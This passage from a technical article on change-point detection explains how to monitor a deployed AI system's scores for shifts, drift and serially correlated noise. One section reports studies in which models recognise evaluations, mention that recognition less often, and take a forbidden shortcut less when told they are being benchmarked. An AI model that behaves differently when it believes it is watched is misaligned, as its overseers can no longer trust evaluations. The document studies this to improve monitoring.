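and r is the pass rate of the whole stretch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one item provides against a rate of b when the true rate is a. The analyst accepts a split if Λ exceeds 2 log T. When the two rates are close and neither is extreme, Λ is nearly the square of the standardised weighted contrast.

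Without noise, the likelihood ratio Λ is a convex function of the split's position along each flat stretch, so it reaches its maximum at a real change. Some other contrasts fail this test. The likelihood ratio can also replace the CUSUM contrast in wild binary segmentation. Cho and Fryzlewicz (2020), in *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence*, note that the same search principle works with likelihood ratios.

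### Rare failures

Suppose a deployed assistant gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, and an update doubles this to 0.2%. If a long history has established the old rate, n requests at the new rate contribute about 2n KL(0.002, 0.001) to Λ. The divergence is

0.002 log 2 + 0.998 log(0.998/0.999) = 0.00039.

With 365 batches, log T is 5.90, so Λ reaches 2 log T after about

5.90/0.000387 ≈ 15,250 requests.

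By then, the log should contain about 30 harmful answers instead of 15, which gives only about an even chance of detecting the change. A 90% chance takes roughly 30,000 requests. If the history before the update is no longer than the record after it, an even chance takes about 35,000 requests on each side. A test suite with 350 items a day would take 44 days to reach 15,250 requests, and one with 50 items a day would take ten months. A doubling in the rate of a rare failure is therefore much easier to find in deployment logs, if the team can recognise the failures there.

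The Gaussian approximation is too optimistic here. Using the variance at the old rate, it replaces the divergence with 0.0005 and gives 11,800 requests.

The Gaussian approximation is even less reliable for setting thresholds on small batches. A day with 1,000 requests and a failure rate of 0.1% has one expected failure, with a standard deviation of about one. Suppose a team uses a method that searches short intervals and so can compare a single day with the days before it. At the default threshold of 3.44σ for a year, a day with five or more failures counts as a change. If the counts were Gaussian, an excess this large would occur about once in nine years. The actual probability of five or more failures is 0.37%, so the team should expect 1.3 such days a year even if nothing has changed. Under the likelihood ratio, a day needs at least seven failures to count as a change, which happens by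 chance about once in 33 years.

Estimating σ can also fail. If failures average 0.5 per day, most days have none, so the median absolute deviation of the daily counts is zero. The threshold is then zero too, and the method accepts almost any split.

Merging days until each batch has at least ten expected failures helps, but it delays detection. Another option is to set the threshold by simulation. If the failure rate is constant and the requests are independent, every arrangement of the failures among the requests is equally likely. Under those conditions, the analyst can scatter the observed failures at random over all the requests, rerun the whole search, and repeat this thousands of times to see how large Λ gets by chance. This requires neither a Gaussian approximation nor a known failure rate.

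### Reused and fresh tasks

Differences in difficulty cancel when every batch uses the same tasks, and the saving can be calculated. If task i passes with probability p_i, and these probabilities have mean p and variance V, the variance of the batch score is

p(1 − p)/m with fresh tasks in every batch, and

(p(1 − p) − V)/m with the same tasks in every batch.

V measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and it is often large. The coding agent that averaged 63.5% in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues solved about 49% of the tasks in all five attempts and 24% in none, so only about a quarter had mixed results. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave a small Llama 3 model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. The model answered 524 correctly every time and 906 incorrectly every time.

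For the coding agent, differences in task difficulty make up about three quarters of the variance p(1 − p). A team that drew fresh tasks for every batch would therefore need nearly four times as many tasks per batch as a team that reused the same set to get the same noise.

Using the same task list in every batch leaves uncertainty about whether a fall extends to other tasks. Suppose the pass rate on a 50-task list falls by five points because the pass rates on five of the tasks each fall by 50 points. The changes across tasks have a standard deviation of 15 points, so as an estimate of the average fall on all similar tasks, the five points have a standard error of 15/√50, or about two points. Running the same list for more days doesn't reduce this error, but adding tasks does.

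The error may be smaller when changes affect most tasks similarly. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much uncertainty as the variation in the models' answers. This is only one comparison, and a bug that breaks a single tool would probably affect tasks much less evenly.

Replacing the task list creates a change point even if the agent stays the same. With a 58% pass rate and three quarters of the variance due to task difficulty, the difference in score between two equally good lists of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Running both lists for several batches lets the team measure this difference and subtract it. Replacing a few tasks each day avoids a sudden jump, but neighbouring batches then share most of their tasks, so their scores are correlated.

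A company can also save money by running only part of its benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark for a data analysis agent over 52 days. Estimates of the full score from 100 questions had an average error of 2.94 points with random subsets and 2.65 with a fixed subset chosen to cover the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.79 and 1.40 points. The fixed subset's advantage may be larger for monitoring, because any constant error it has cancels when a team compares batches.

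### Noise between identical runs

Recent measurements give an idea of σ for real systems. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations on 500 tasks and found that the standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point quality index for five runs of one coding agent. On half of its 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others.

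Language models' scores on benchmark questions can be steadier. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs per benchmark with different random seeds, in which almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Benchmarks with 100 or 180 questions were among the most variable, while several large ones had an average standard deviation of 0.2 points or less. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variability of any single benchmark.

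A team that tests one open-ended task faces more noise relative to the changes it wants to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and language model 52 times and scored each improved model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores.

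Switching to a larger language model raised the score by 0.0091, or about 0.85σ. With the default threshold, binary segmentation would need about 21 runs on each side of the switch for an even chance of detecting it.

These scores also had extreme values. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, and these runs included the seven highest scores. The highest was 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. A score of 0.829 is about eight standard deviations above the typical score, which was near 0.74, so a single run like this could create a false change point. A monitor for a continuous score should therefore check for such runs first or limit the influence of extreme values.

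Most of these experiments repeated runs over a short period, so they estimate the size of the noise but give little evidence on whether a bad day makes the next day more likely to be bad. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the servers behind a hosted model can change at any time, and that the variation they measured includes any such changes.

### Correlation between batches

Several features of a deployed system can make scores from neighbouring batches correlated. A busy or faulty server may affect scores for days. A grader whose standards drift pushes consecutive scores in the same direction. Returning users bring similar requests each day. If a cache returns stored answers, a reused test list gets the same score until the cache expires. The next score is based on new answers, so the series looks like a jump between two stretches with unusually little variation.

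The long-run variance describes the combined effect of noise and correlation. *Optimal Difference-based Variance Estimators in Time Series* (2021) defines it as the limit of n times the variance of the mean of n noise values, which equals the sum of the autocovariances at all lags. For independent batches, it is σ². In a first-order autoregressive model, each noise value is ρ times the previous one plus a new independent term, and the long-run variance is

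σ²(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, this is 1.86σ². The contrast's standard deviation over long stretches is then 1.36σ instead of σ, so a threshold of 3.44σ is equivalent to one of about 2.5σ with independent noise. A false alarm at any one split is about 20 times as likely.

Song simulated stronger correlation by generating 1,000 flat records of 120 observations with ρ = 0.5, and set the threshold by shuffling individual observations, which treats them as independent. The test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the records but did so in 48.8%. In *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026), a different method still worked well at ρ = 0.2 but found more false changes when the correlation was stronger. *SCAN* (2026) reports that both binary segmentation and PELT did worse when the noise was correlated.

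There is less evidence on how strongly the scores of real AI systems are correlated. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift but attributed about 20% of the variance to daily and weekly rhythms, with a total range of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggested server load as a possible cause but did not test it.

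The paper's data are also close to what independent answers would produce. It tests nearly 90 frequencies at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests, so about four should look significant by chance, and it reports six. Its figures imply a variance of about 0.0069 for the ten-answer averages. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so if they were independent, the variance would be 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. These values are so close that a large rhythm is unlikely.

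*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a five-day test of GPT-4.1 in which responses were faster at the weekend but average performance stayed fairly stable. Neither study settles the question for other systems. Running each batch at the same time of day is a simple precaution, and a batch that covers a full week averages out differences between days of the week.

Correlation between batches matters more when the batches are larger. Suppose server conditions move the coding agent's expected pass rate up and down with a standard deviation of one point, and this effect has a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next. Adding tasks reduces the sampling noise but not the server effect, so a larger share of the remaining variation is correlated.

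| Tasks per day | Standard deviation of a daily score | Correlation with the next day | Long-run variance divided by σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 350 | 2.8 points | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 3,500 | 1.3 points | 0.47 | 5.7 |

With 350 tasks a day, the correlation between neighbouring days is only 0.10, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a year of data. The long-run variance is still twice σ², because the server effect fades slowly and small correlations at many lags add up. A team that checks only neighbouring days could easily miss this extra variance.

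### Thresholds that allow for correlation

The simplest remedy is to replace σ in the threshold with the square root of the long-run variance. *Multiscale change point detection for dependent data* (2018) does this for another segmentation method and proves that the method still finds the right number of changes as the record grows.

The long-run variance is hard to estimate when the record may contain changes. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) points out that shifts in the mean create apparent autocorrelation even if the noise is independent. For example, if the expected score jumps by one σ halfway through a long record and an analyst ignores the jump, summing the autocovariances over ten lags gives a long-run variance of about 6σ² instead of σ². A threshold based on that estimate would be too high and could hide smaller changes.

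The analyst can make a variance estimate less sensitive to jumps by dividing a year into blocks of ten days, averaging each block, and taking the differences between neighbouring averages. Half the mean squared difference, multiplied by ten, estimates the long-run variance. A one-σ jump affects only one or two of the 35 differences and adds at most about 0.14σ² to the estimate. However, with so few blocks, the estimated standard deviation has an error of around 15%, and it will be too low if the correlation lasts much longer than ten days. *Change point analysis with irregular signals* (2024) reports that tests using an estimated long-run variance gave too many false alarms when records were short or correlation was strong.

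Shuffling whole blocks of observations preserves most of the correlation within each block. In Song's experiment, this reduced the false alarm rate from 48.8% to 10.4% with blocks of five observations and to 4.5% with blocks of 20. But the chance of detecting a real shift of 0.85 standard deviations fell from 70% to 22% as the blocks grew, since 120 observations make only six blocks of 20.

Cho and Fryzlewicz avoid estimating the long-run variance by modelling the correlation and the changes together. Their method has three steps.

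1. It ranks candidate changes by their contrasts, using wild binary segmentation 2.
2. It looks for the largest gaps between successive contrasts on a logarithmic scale and keeps only the sets of candidates that end at one of these gaps.
3. Starting with the largest set, it fits a separate mean to each stretch, together with an autoregressive model of the noise. It then uses the Schwarz criterion to decide whether to discard the most recently added candidates.

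Starting with the largest set matters because, if the fit leaves out a change, an autoregressive model can absorb it as strongly correlated noise. The criterion may then wrongly favour a model with no changes.

In one of Cho and Fryzlewicz's simulations, with five changes and strongly correlated noise, their method found the right number of changes in 87% of records, compared with 13% to 77% for three competitors. In another, neighbouring noise values tended to have opposite signs, so the long-run variance was close to zero. The 2018 multiscale method underestimated this variance and reported false changes in all 1,000 records without changes, while Cho and Fryzlewicz's method reported none. With 15 changes and a correlation of 0.9, however, their method found the right number in only 32% of records.

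All these remedies assume that the correlation pattern stays constant. A new cache or a change in how requests are distributed between servers could alter it without changing the expected score. In simulations with changing correlation, *Distributional change point analysis* (2026) found that several existing methods raised false alarms in nearly every flat record. For detecting changes in the correlation itself, *Multiple change-point detection for non-stationary time series using wild binary segmentation* (2017) gives a consistent method that covers both variance and autocorrelation.

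### Theorems that survive dependence

The consistency proofs for binary segmentation and its variants need the noise to average out over long stretches, but they don't need it to be independent. Cho and Fryzlewicz assume this directly, requiring the sum of the noise over every stretch of L batches to stay below √L times a power of log T. Many kinds of short-lived correlation satisfy this condition. They increase the constants in the threshold and the required jump size, but the required spacing still grows at almost the same rate. With ρ = 0.3, for example, a jump must be 36% larger, or have 86% more batches on each side, to stand out as clearly as it would with independent noise.

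*Change Point Detection in the Mean of High-Dimensional Time Series Data* (2019) proves consistency for a form of binary segmentation that searches many correlated series at once for changes. Cho and Fryzlewicz prove consistency for their method when the number of changes is fixed and every stretch between changes is at least a fixed share of the record. The second condition excludes incidents that stay two weeks long as the record grows.

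*Consistent Kernel Change-Point Detection under m-Dependence for Text Segmentation* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2025) proves a similar result for a penalised method when correlation disappears beyond a fixed number of observations. Such a theorem may guarantee little for a short record. Even if only neighbouring batches are correlated, the smallest penalty the proof allows is larger than any possible improvement in fit until the record has about 75,000 batches. A team that applied such a penalty to a year of daily scores would never report a change.

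## Gradual drift and shifts that the average hides

The consistency theorems assume that the expected score stays flat between sudden jumps. A faulty release can produce a jump, but some changes are gradual. Users may bring slightly harder requests each month, or a benchmark may decay as outside software changes. The expected score then drifts without jumping, but binary segmentation still reports jumps.

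### A staircase from a straight line

Suppose the expected score falls by β points per batch throughout a stretch of L batches. Wherever the analyst splits the stretch, the means on the two sides differ by βL/2, because the centres of the two parts are always L/2 batches apart. Only the CUSUM factor varies with the split. It is largest in the middle, where it equals √L/2, so the noiseless contrast peaks there at

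βL^(3/2)/4.

If this exceeds the threshold, the method cuts the stretch in half. Each half is a ramp with the same slope, so the method keeps halving them until the stretches are no longer than (4ζ/β)^(2/3) batches.

If the pass rate of the coding agent with 350 tasks a day falls evenly by ten points over a year, the contrast is 47.8 points on the whole year, 16.9 on each half and 6.0 on each quarter, against a threshold of 9.06. Without noise, the method therefore reports three changes between four levels, each 2.5 points below the one before.

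With more data, binary segmentation reports more changes but doesn't describe the slide any better. At 3,500 tasks a day instead of 350, the noise and the threshold are lower, and the method reports seven changes for the same slide. It also reports seven if the slide continues at the original rate for two years with 350 tasks a day.

The dates of the cuts depend on where the record begins and ends. For the full year they are about days 91, 182 and 274. If the analyst leaves out the first 91 days, they move to about days 160, 228 and 296, although the agent's decline is the same. Noise also typically moves the first cut by about four weeks, because the contrast is nearly flat around its peak. A team that looked up these dates in its release record could easily blame whichever release was nearby. The last level is misleading too, since it averages the final quarter and is therefore 1.25 points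 above the expected score on the last day.

A run of similar steps in the same direction may be gradual drift rather than separate shifts. An analyst can check by fitting a straight line to the same data. In this example, without noise, the four flat levels leave a sum of squared residuals of about 27σ², while the line leaves none and has fewer parameters.

### Changes large enough to matter

With enough data, an ordinary test detects changes too small to act on. For example, the mid-year test at a known date needed a fall of only 0.54 points. A test for a relevant change is more useful. The team states a size Δ and tests the null hypothesis that the shift is no larger than Δ, rather than that it is exactly zero.

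If the date is known, an analyst who accepts a 5% error rate rejects this hypothesis when the observed difference exceeds Δ plus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error here is 0.28 points, so with Δ = 3 the observed fall must be larger than 3.45 points. If the date is unknown, the analyst can first use binary segmentation with the usual threshold to find a candidate date. A three-point fall in mid-year has a contrast of 28.7 points, far above that threshold, so searching for the date would exaggerate the size of the fall only slightly.

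Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the change is small. A team that wants to show that it is small has to reverse the hypotheses, and can conclude that the fall is below three points only if the observed fall is less than 2.55 points.

This test can miss slow drift if the analyst applies it to each step separately. In the staircase above, every step is 2.5 points, so none is relevant at Δ = 3, even though the agent has lost ten points in total. Comparing later scores with a fixed baseline, such as the average of the first 28 days, is safer. The expected score drops three points below its starting level after about 110 days. But the difference between two 28-day averages has a standard error of 0.71 points, so it must reach 4.2 points to pass the test, which happens around day 180. A team that checked every 28-day window would need a stricter limit and a longer wait.

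### Changes of slope

If drift is common, an analyst can model the expected score as a series of connected straight lines and look for the bends. The contrast at a candidate bend is the square root of the drop in the residual sum of squares when the analyst replaces the best-fitting straight line with the best-fitting line bent at that point. Without noise, this contrast is zero everywhere on a steady ramp, so the staircase of detected shifts disappears.

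With jumps, the contrast is highest at a true change, but with bends it may not be. Fryzlewicz gives the example of a signal that rises for 200 observations, stays level for 200 and falls for 200. The bends are at 200 and 400, but the contrast has a single peak near 300, and neither true bend is a local maximum. This happens because the best-fitting line with one bend rises to the middle of the level stretch and then falls. Plain binary segmentation cuts at 300, then finds the real bends in the two halves, so it reports three changes instead of two.

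Look-ahead binary segmentation, which Fryzlewicz proposed in August 2026, corrects the cut afterwards.

1. Find the largest contrast on the stretch. If it doesn't exceed the threshold, return no changes.
2. Otherwise, make a provisional cut there and run the whole procedure on each part.
3. If either part returns changes, take the last one on the left and the first one on the right as the ends of a narrower stretch. If one side has none, keep the original end on that side.
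4. Recompute the contrast on the narrower stretch. If it exceeds the threshold, record a change at the new maximum, and if not, discard the provisional cut.
5. If neither part returned any changes, keep the provisional cut.

In the example, searching the two parts finds bends at 200 and 400. The signal between them is straight, so the retest finds no bend and the method discards the cut at 300. If a provisional cut lands on a real bend, searching the two parts misses it, but the retest then finds it in a stretch that contains no other bend.

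Fryzlewicz proves that, with probability tending to one, the method finds exactly the right number of bends and places each within a constant times

√(T log T)

batches of the truth. The theorem assumes independent noise, a fixed number of bends at fixed relative positions, and slope changes that shrink in proportion to 1/T. These conditions describe one curve sampled more and more finely. If a team replaced its daily batches with hourly ones of the same size, the bound would grow about sixfold in batches, but would shrink to about a quarter in days. The theorem also requires the noiseless search to end after finitely many cuts and to have one clear peak on every stretch with a bend in it.

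Bends are harder to detect than jumps because the score barely moves at first. If the pass rate is flat for x days and then falls by β points a day for x days, the contrast at the bend is βx^(3/2)/√24. For a fall of ten points a year, the contrast reaches 9.06 points when x is about 138 days, by which time the score has fallen 3.8 points. A sudden fall of 3.8 points would reach the same contrast with only about 12 days on each side.

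In Fryzlewicz's simulations, the basic method found the right number of bends in 98% of noisy records of a signal shaped like a flat-topped hill. Doubling the noise reduced this to 74%. The method did worse on a signal with 19 bends, finding the right number in 76% of records at the lower noise level and 10% at the higher one. When noise hides the changes in both parts, step 5 keeps the provisional cut, even if it is in the wrong place. An extended version also searches the stretches between five equally spaced points at every step, which raised the figures for the 19-bend signal to 99% and 75%.

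Across ten settings, the extended version averaged 83%, close to the 84% of CPOP, which finds the best penalised fit exactly but took about 40 times as long. A method that looks for jumps and bends together averaged only 24%. That method was at a disadvantage because it couldn't use the signals' continuity, and because some of the bends were closer together than its theory allows. Still, an analyst who doesn't know which kind of change to expect will probably lose some power.

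The look-ahead step could also help with jumps, although the theorem covers only bends. For the agent whose pass rate dropped by six points after day 176 and again after day 190, plain binary segmentation tends to make a false cut between the two drops. If the same procedure used the CUSUM contrast, the searches on either side of that cut would return days 176 and 190, and the retest on the flat days between them would remove the false cut. The step would not help with a short dip that the first scan misses, because the procedure would stop before making any cut.

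### Groups that move in opposite directions

An update can make an agent better at some tasks and worse at others without changing its overall pass rate. A monitor that tracks only the average cannot detect this. Song simulated 200 scores over 120 observations, with a small rise in every score halfway through. A scan of their average detected the change in 443 of 500 records. Song then reversed the sign of half the scores, so that 100 rose and 100 fell by the same amount. The same scan detected the change in 34 records, or about 7%, against a target false alarm rate of 5%.

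The remedy is to compute a contrast for each group of tasks or users and then combine the contrasts. The best way to combine them depends on how many groups change. Suppose the 350 daily tasks form 20 equal groups with similar pass rates. Each group's score has a standard deviation of 11.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the overall score. The table shows how large a lasting change that starts halfway through a year must be for each statistic to reach its threshold.

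| What changes | Average of all tasks | Largest of 20 contrasts | Sum of 20 squared contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups fall | 0.95 points | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Half fall, half rise equally | never | 5.2 points | 1.4 points |
| One group falls | 19 points | 5.2 points | 6.4 points |

The threshold for the largest contrast rises from 3.4 to 4.2 standard deviations to allow for searching 20 times as many contrasts. At a single split, the limit for the sum is about as likely to give a false alarm as the default threshold. The extra multiple testing therefore accounts for relatively little of the lost sensitivity to a general fall, most of which comes from dividing the tasks into small, noisy groups. A team worried about both general and local regressions could run two of these scans, with slightly higher thresholds to allow for the second search.

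With more scores, the sum becomes much worse at finding a change in just one of them. Song's energy scan, which compares whole vectors of scores by the distances between them, has the same weakness. When only one score shifted, the scan's detection rate fell from 84% with five scores to 16% with 200. The rate fell less, from 89% to 67%, when taking the largest contrast.

Sparsified binary segmentation, by Cho and Fryzlewicz, is a compromise between the two. At each possible split, it adds up only the contrasts that exceed a threshold. It cuts where this sum is largest, provided the sum is also positive at nearby splits, and stops when no contrast exceeds the threshold. Cho and Fryzlewicz designed it for changes in the variance and correlation of many series, and compared it with simpler rules on two examples with 100 series each.

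In one example, only one of 100 series changed. The average contrast peaked far from the true date because the other 99 series obscured the change, while the largest contrast and the thresholded sum both located it. In the other example, half the series changed, but strong correlation over time also gave them large contrasts at the wrong dates. The largest contrast therefore picked a wrong date, while the average and the thresholded sum still located the change. However, the thresholded sum is zero unless at least one series exceeds the threshold by itself. If all 20 groups in the table fell by 1.4 points, each would have a contrast of only about 1.2 standard deviations, and the method would probably miss the fall.

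### A new distribution with the same mean

Suppose a grader rates answers from 0 to 10. Before an update, every answer gets about 7. Afterwards, half get 9 and half get 5. The mean is still about 7, but users will notice the difference. A single pass-or-fail item can't change while its mean stays the same, because its pass probability determines its whole distribution.

If the team knows what kind of change it is worried about, it can define a new score that measures it. For example, the share of answers rated below 6 is an ordinary failure rate, so the CUSUM contrast and its theory apply directly. Kernel and graph methods are for changes that the team can't specify in advance.

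A kernel is a function that measures how similar two observations are, such as two ratings or two embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content of a text). Kernel methods compare the outputs before and after a split through the quantity

average similarity before + average similarity after − 2 × average similarity across the split.

With a suitable kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Multiplying it by k(T − k)/T gives the square of a CUSUM contrast, computed on a long list of features that the kernel defines implicitly. The peak property for vectors therefore also holds here, as long as the whole distribution stays constant between changes.

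A scan that can detect any change in principle may still have little chance of detecting one in a real record. Song simulated a change that kept all the measurements' means and covariances the same but changed how far observations tended to lie from the centre. The energy scan, which is equivalent to a kernel scan, detected it in 6% of records with five measurements per observation and in 97% with 200, because every extra measurement carried part of the signal. Extra measurements that don't change make detection harder. In another simulation, only the correlations among the first five measurements changed, and a graph-based scan's detection rate fell from 90% with five measurements to 6% with 200.

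Graph-based scans link each observation to the ones most similar to it and count the links that cross a candidate split. Few crossing links suggest that the outputs before and after the split differ. VanderDoes and Chenouri (2025), in *Graph-based Change Point Detection for Functional Data*, use these scans within binary segmentation. They explain that the original count of crossing links suits changes in the mean near the middle of a record, while a weighted count does better near the ends. For more general changes, they recommend statistics that also measure whether one side has unusually many internal links. They set thresholds by shuffling the observations, which again requires independence.

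The choice of which links to count also affects the estimated date of a change. For the change in distance from the centre, Song's scan of crossing links detected 499 of 500 changes but typically dated them to observation 34 instead of 60. A statistic that also used internal links, computed on the same graphs, detected all 500 with a median error of one observation. In binary segmentation, a cut at 34 would be permanent, and the real change would still have to be found in the remaining data. A high detection rate alone is therefore a poor reason to use a new contrast in the recursion.

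In deployment logs, such changes may come from users. Yang, in *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, tested detectors on embeddings of the inputs to language models. When the arrangement of the embeddings changed but their average did not, a kernel distance ranked drifted data above undrifted data with an AUC of 0.782. A distance based on how clusters merge as points further apart are linked scored 0.858. Classical methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and every method had only moderate power to detect changes of style.

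### Stable in tests, different in use

All these methods detect changes in the data that the team collects, but an AI system may behave differently in tests than in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, found that every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably tell AISI's evaluation scenarios from deployment data. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

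Counting how often a model mentions being tested is an unreliable way to track how often it recognises tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this recognition in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Monitoring disclosures would have shown a fall while recognition was rising.

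A constant gap between behaviour in tests and in use would cancel out when batches are compared, but the gap can change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that measured how often two versions of an Anthropic model took a forbidden shortcut in an environment built to tempt them. The rate fell from 57% in Claude Fable 5.1 to 34% in 5.2. With a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it fell from 53% to 7%. The added line doubled the apparent improvement from 23 to 46 percentage points. Both versions faced the same environment, so an analyst who saw only one of these comparisons would have found a clear change with no sign that its size depended on the prompt's wording.

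A model can also do worse in evaluations than in production. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A team that rewords its test prompts could therefore create a change point by altering how the model interprets the purpose of the test.

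Teams also can't yet subtract the effect, because its size is largely unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

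No statistic solves this problem because, by Song's result, a change that doesn't affect the distribution of test scores can't be detected. The team needs data from actual use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluation and production directly. A team with comparable scores from both could run binary segmentation on the difference between them. If the two scores are independent and equally noisy, σ is 41% higher for the difference than for either score alone, so detecting a shift of a given size takes twice as many items per batch in each series. A shift in the difference would mean that the test had become a better or worse guide to behaviour in use, even if the test score had stayed flat.

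## Applying the rule again after every batch

The theorems so far cover a single analysis of a finished record, but a team that monitors an agent has a record that grows every day. The obvious approach is to rerun binary segmentation each morning and raise an alarm when it flags a change. If the expected score has stayed constant, binary segmentation flags a change only when its first scan crosses the threshold, so false alarms depend on that scan alone.

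### The cost of looking every day

Fryzlewicz's Theorem 3.1 bounds the chance of an error on one record of length T by C/T. A monitor that runs forever analyses records of every length, and the sum C/1 + C/2 + C/3 + … grows without bound. The theorem therefore gives no bound on the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm.

With the default threshold, false alarms do eventually happen, although the divergent bound alone doesn't prove it. The split that separates the newest batch from all the earlier ones is enough to show this. With Gaussian noise on a flat record, its contrast divided by σ is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, and its values on different days are independent. The chance that it exceeds √(2 log t) on day t shrinks only slightly faster than 1/t, so these chances add up to infinity and, because the values are independent, an alarm is certain eventually.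 If the team starts monitoring after 28 days, this split alone has about a 46% chance of causing a false alarm by the end of the first year, and the other splits increase the overall chance.

Economists ran into the same problem when testing for breaks in their data. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) pointed out that an analyst who repeats a one-shot test whenever new data arrive will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the running total of pure noise, divided by its standard deviation, sooner or later exceeds any fixed limit.

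### Spending an error budget

One repair is to fix the total chance of a false alarm at 5% and divide it among all the looks. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the team can spend 0.05 × (6/π²)/t² on day t and share that amount equally among the day's t − 1 splits. The contrast at one split exceeds uσ with probability at most 2 exp(−u²/2), which leads to the threshold

ζ_t = σ√(2 log(66 t²(t − 1))).

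At t = 365, this threshold is about 6.6σ, compared with 3.44σ for the default. The contrast of a recent change grows with the square root of the number of batches since the change, so the team needs about 3.7 times as many batches to detect a change of the same size. For the coding agent with 350 tasks a day, the threshold rises from 9.1 to 17.5 points. A lasting fall that begins halfway through the year must then be 1.8 points, instead of 0.95, to reach the threshold.

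This threshold is conservative because it adds up the false-alarm probabilities for all splits and all days as if no two false alarms could coincide. They can, because today's comparison of the last 30 days with the previous 300 is almost the same as yesterday's. The 1/t² schedule is also wasteful. It assigns 61% of the false-alarm budget to day 1, when there is nothing to split, and has used 98% by day 28.

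Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, prove a similar result for the same daily scan. Their threshold is √8 × σ√log(t/α), where α is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. At t = 365 and α = 5%, that is 8.4σ. They say any constant above 2 could replace √8, which lowers the threshold to about 6σ. If the team has data from a period without changes, they recommend setting the threshold by simulation.

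The simulation has to copy the whole monitoring procedure. The analyst simulates many years with no shift, runs every daily scan on each of them, and picks a threshold that only 5% of the years ever cross. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) provides software for this. To control false alarms over an unlimited period, it compares the squared contrast with a multiple of log t + √log t, which keeps rising with t. A constant limit is enough if the team only wants a given average run length.

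Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that a rule that might never raise a false alarm has an infinite average run length, while a rule with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A team that can investigate a false alarm every few years may prefer a rule with a finite average run length because its threshold doesn't grow.

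The average run length can be misleading, though. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) constructs a rule that usually raises an alarm in the first round, whatever the data, and otherwise uses a very high threshold. With suitable settings, it can raise a false alarm immediately 99% of the time and still have an average run length of 1,000 rounds. A better guarantee also limits early alarms, for example by capping the chance of a false alarm within d days at d/1,000, or 3% in the first month.

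Computing time matters little for daily batches, since a full scan at the end of a year has only 364 splits. For a log cut into one-second slots, a full scan after every slot soon becomes too slow. The method in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025), which gridcp implements, checks only a few splits, close together in the recent past and further apart in the distant past. If the change happened less than halfway back in the record, at least one of these splits falls at or after the change, with at least half of the data since the change still following it. In a long record, the contrast at that split is at most about 29% lower than at the true date, so the delay at most roughly doubles. The number of stored totals grows only logarithmically with the length of the record.

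### The newest change

Theorem 3.1 requires every change, including the newest, to be some distance from the end of the record. With the constants set to one, T^(3/4) is about 84 days for a one-year record. A monitor that had to wait 84 days after each update would be of little use.

A single recent change is visible much sooner. With a long flat history, a jump of κ contributes about κ√k to the contrast after k batches, which reaches the default threshold when k is about

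2σ² log T/κ².

If the jump is as large as σ, this is about 12 days. For a five-point fall in the agent's pass rate, it is between three and four days, or about 12 with the 6.6σ threshold. The theorem requires more because it covers every arrangement of changes, including those where changes mask one another on the full record, which can't happen when the stretch being examined has only one change.

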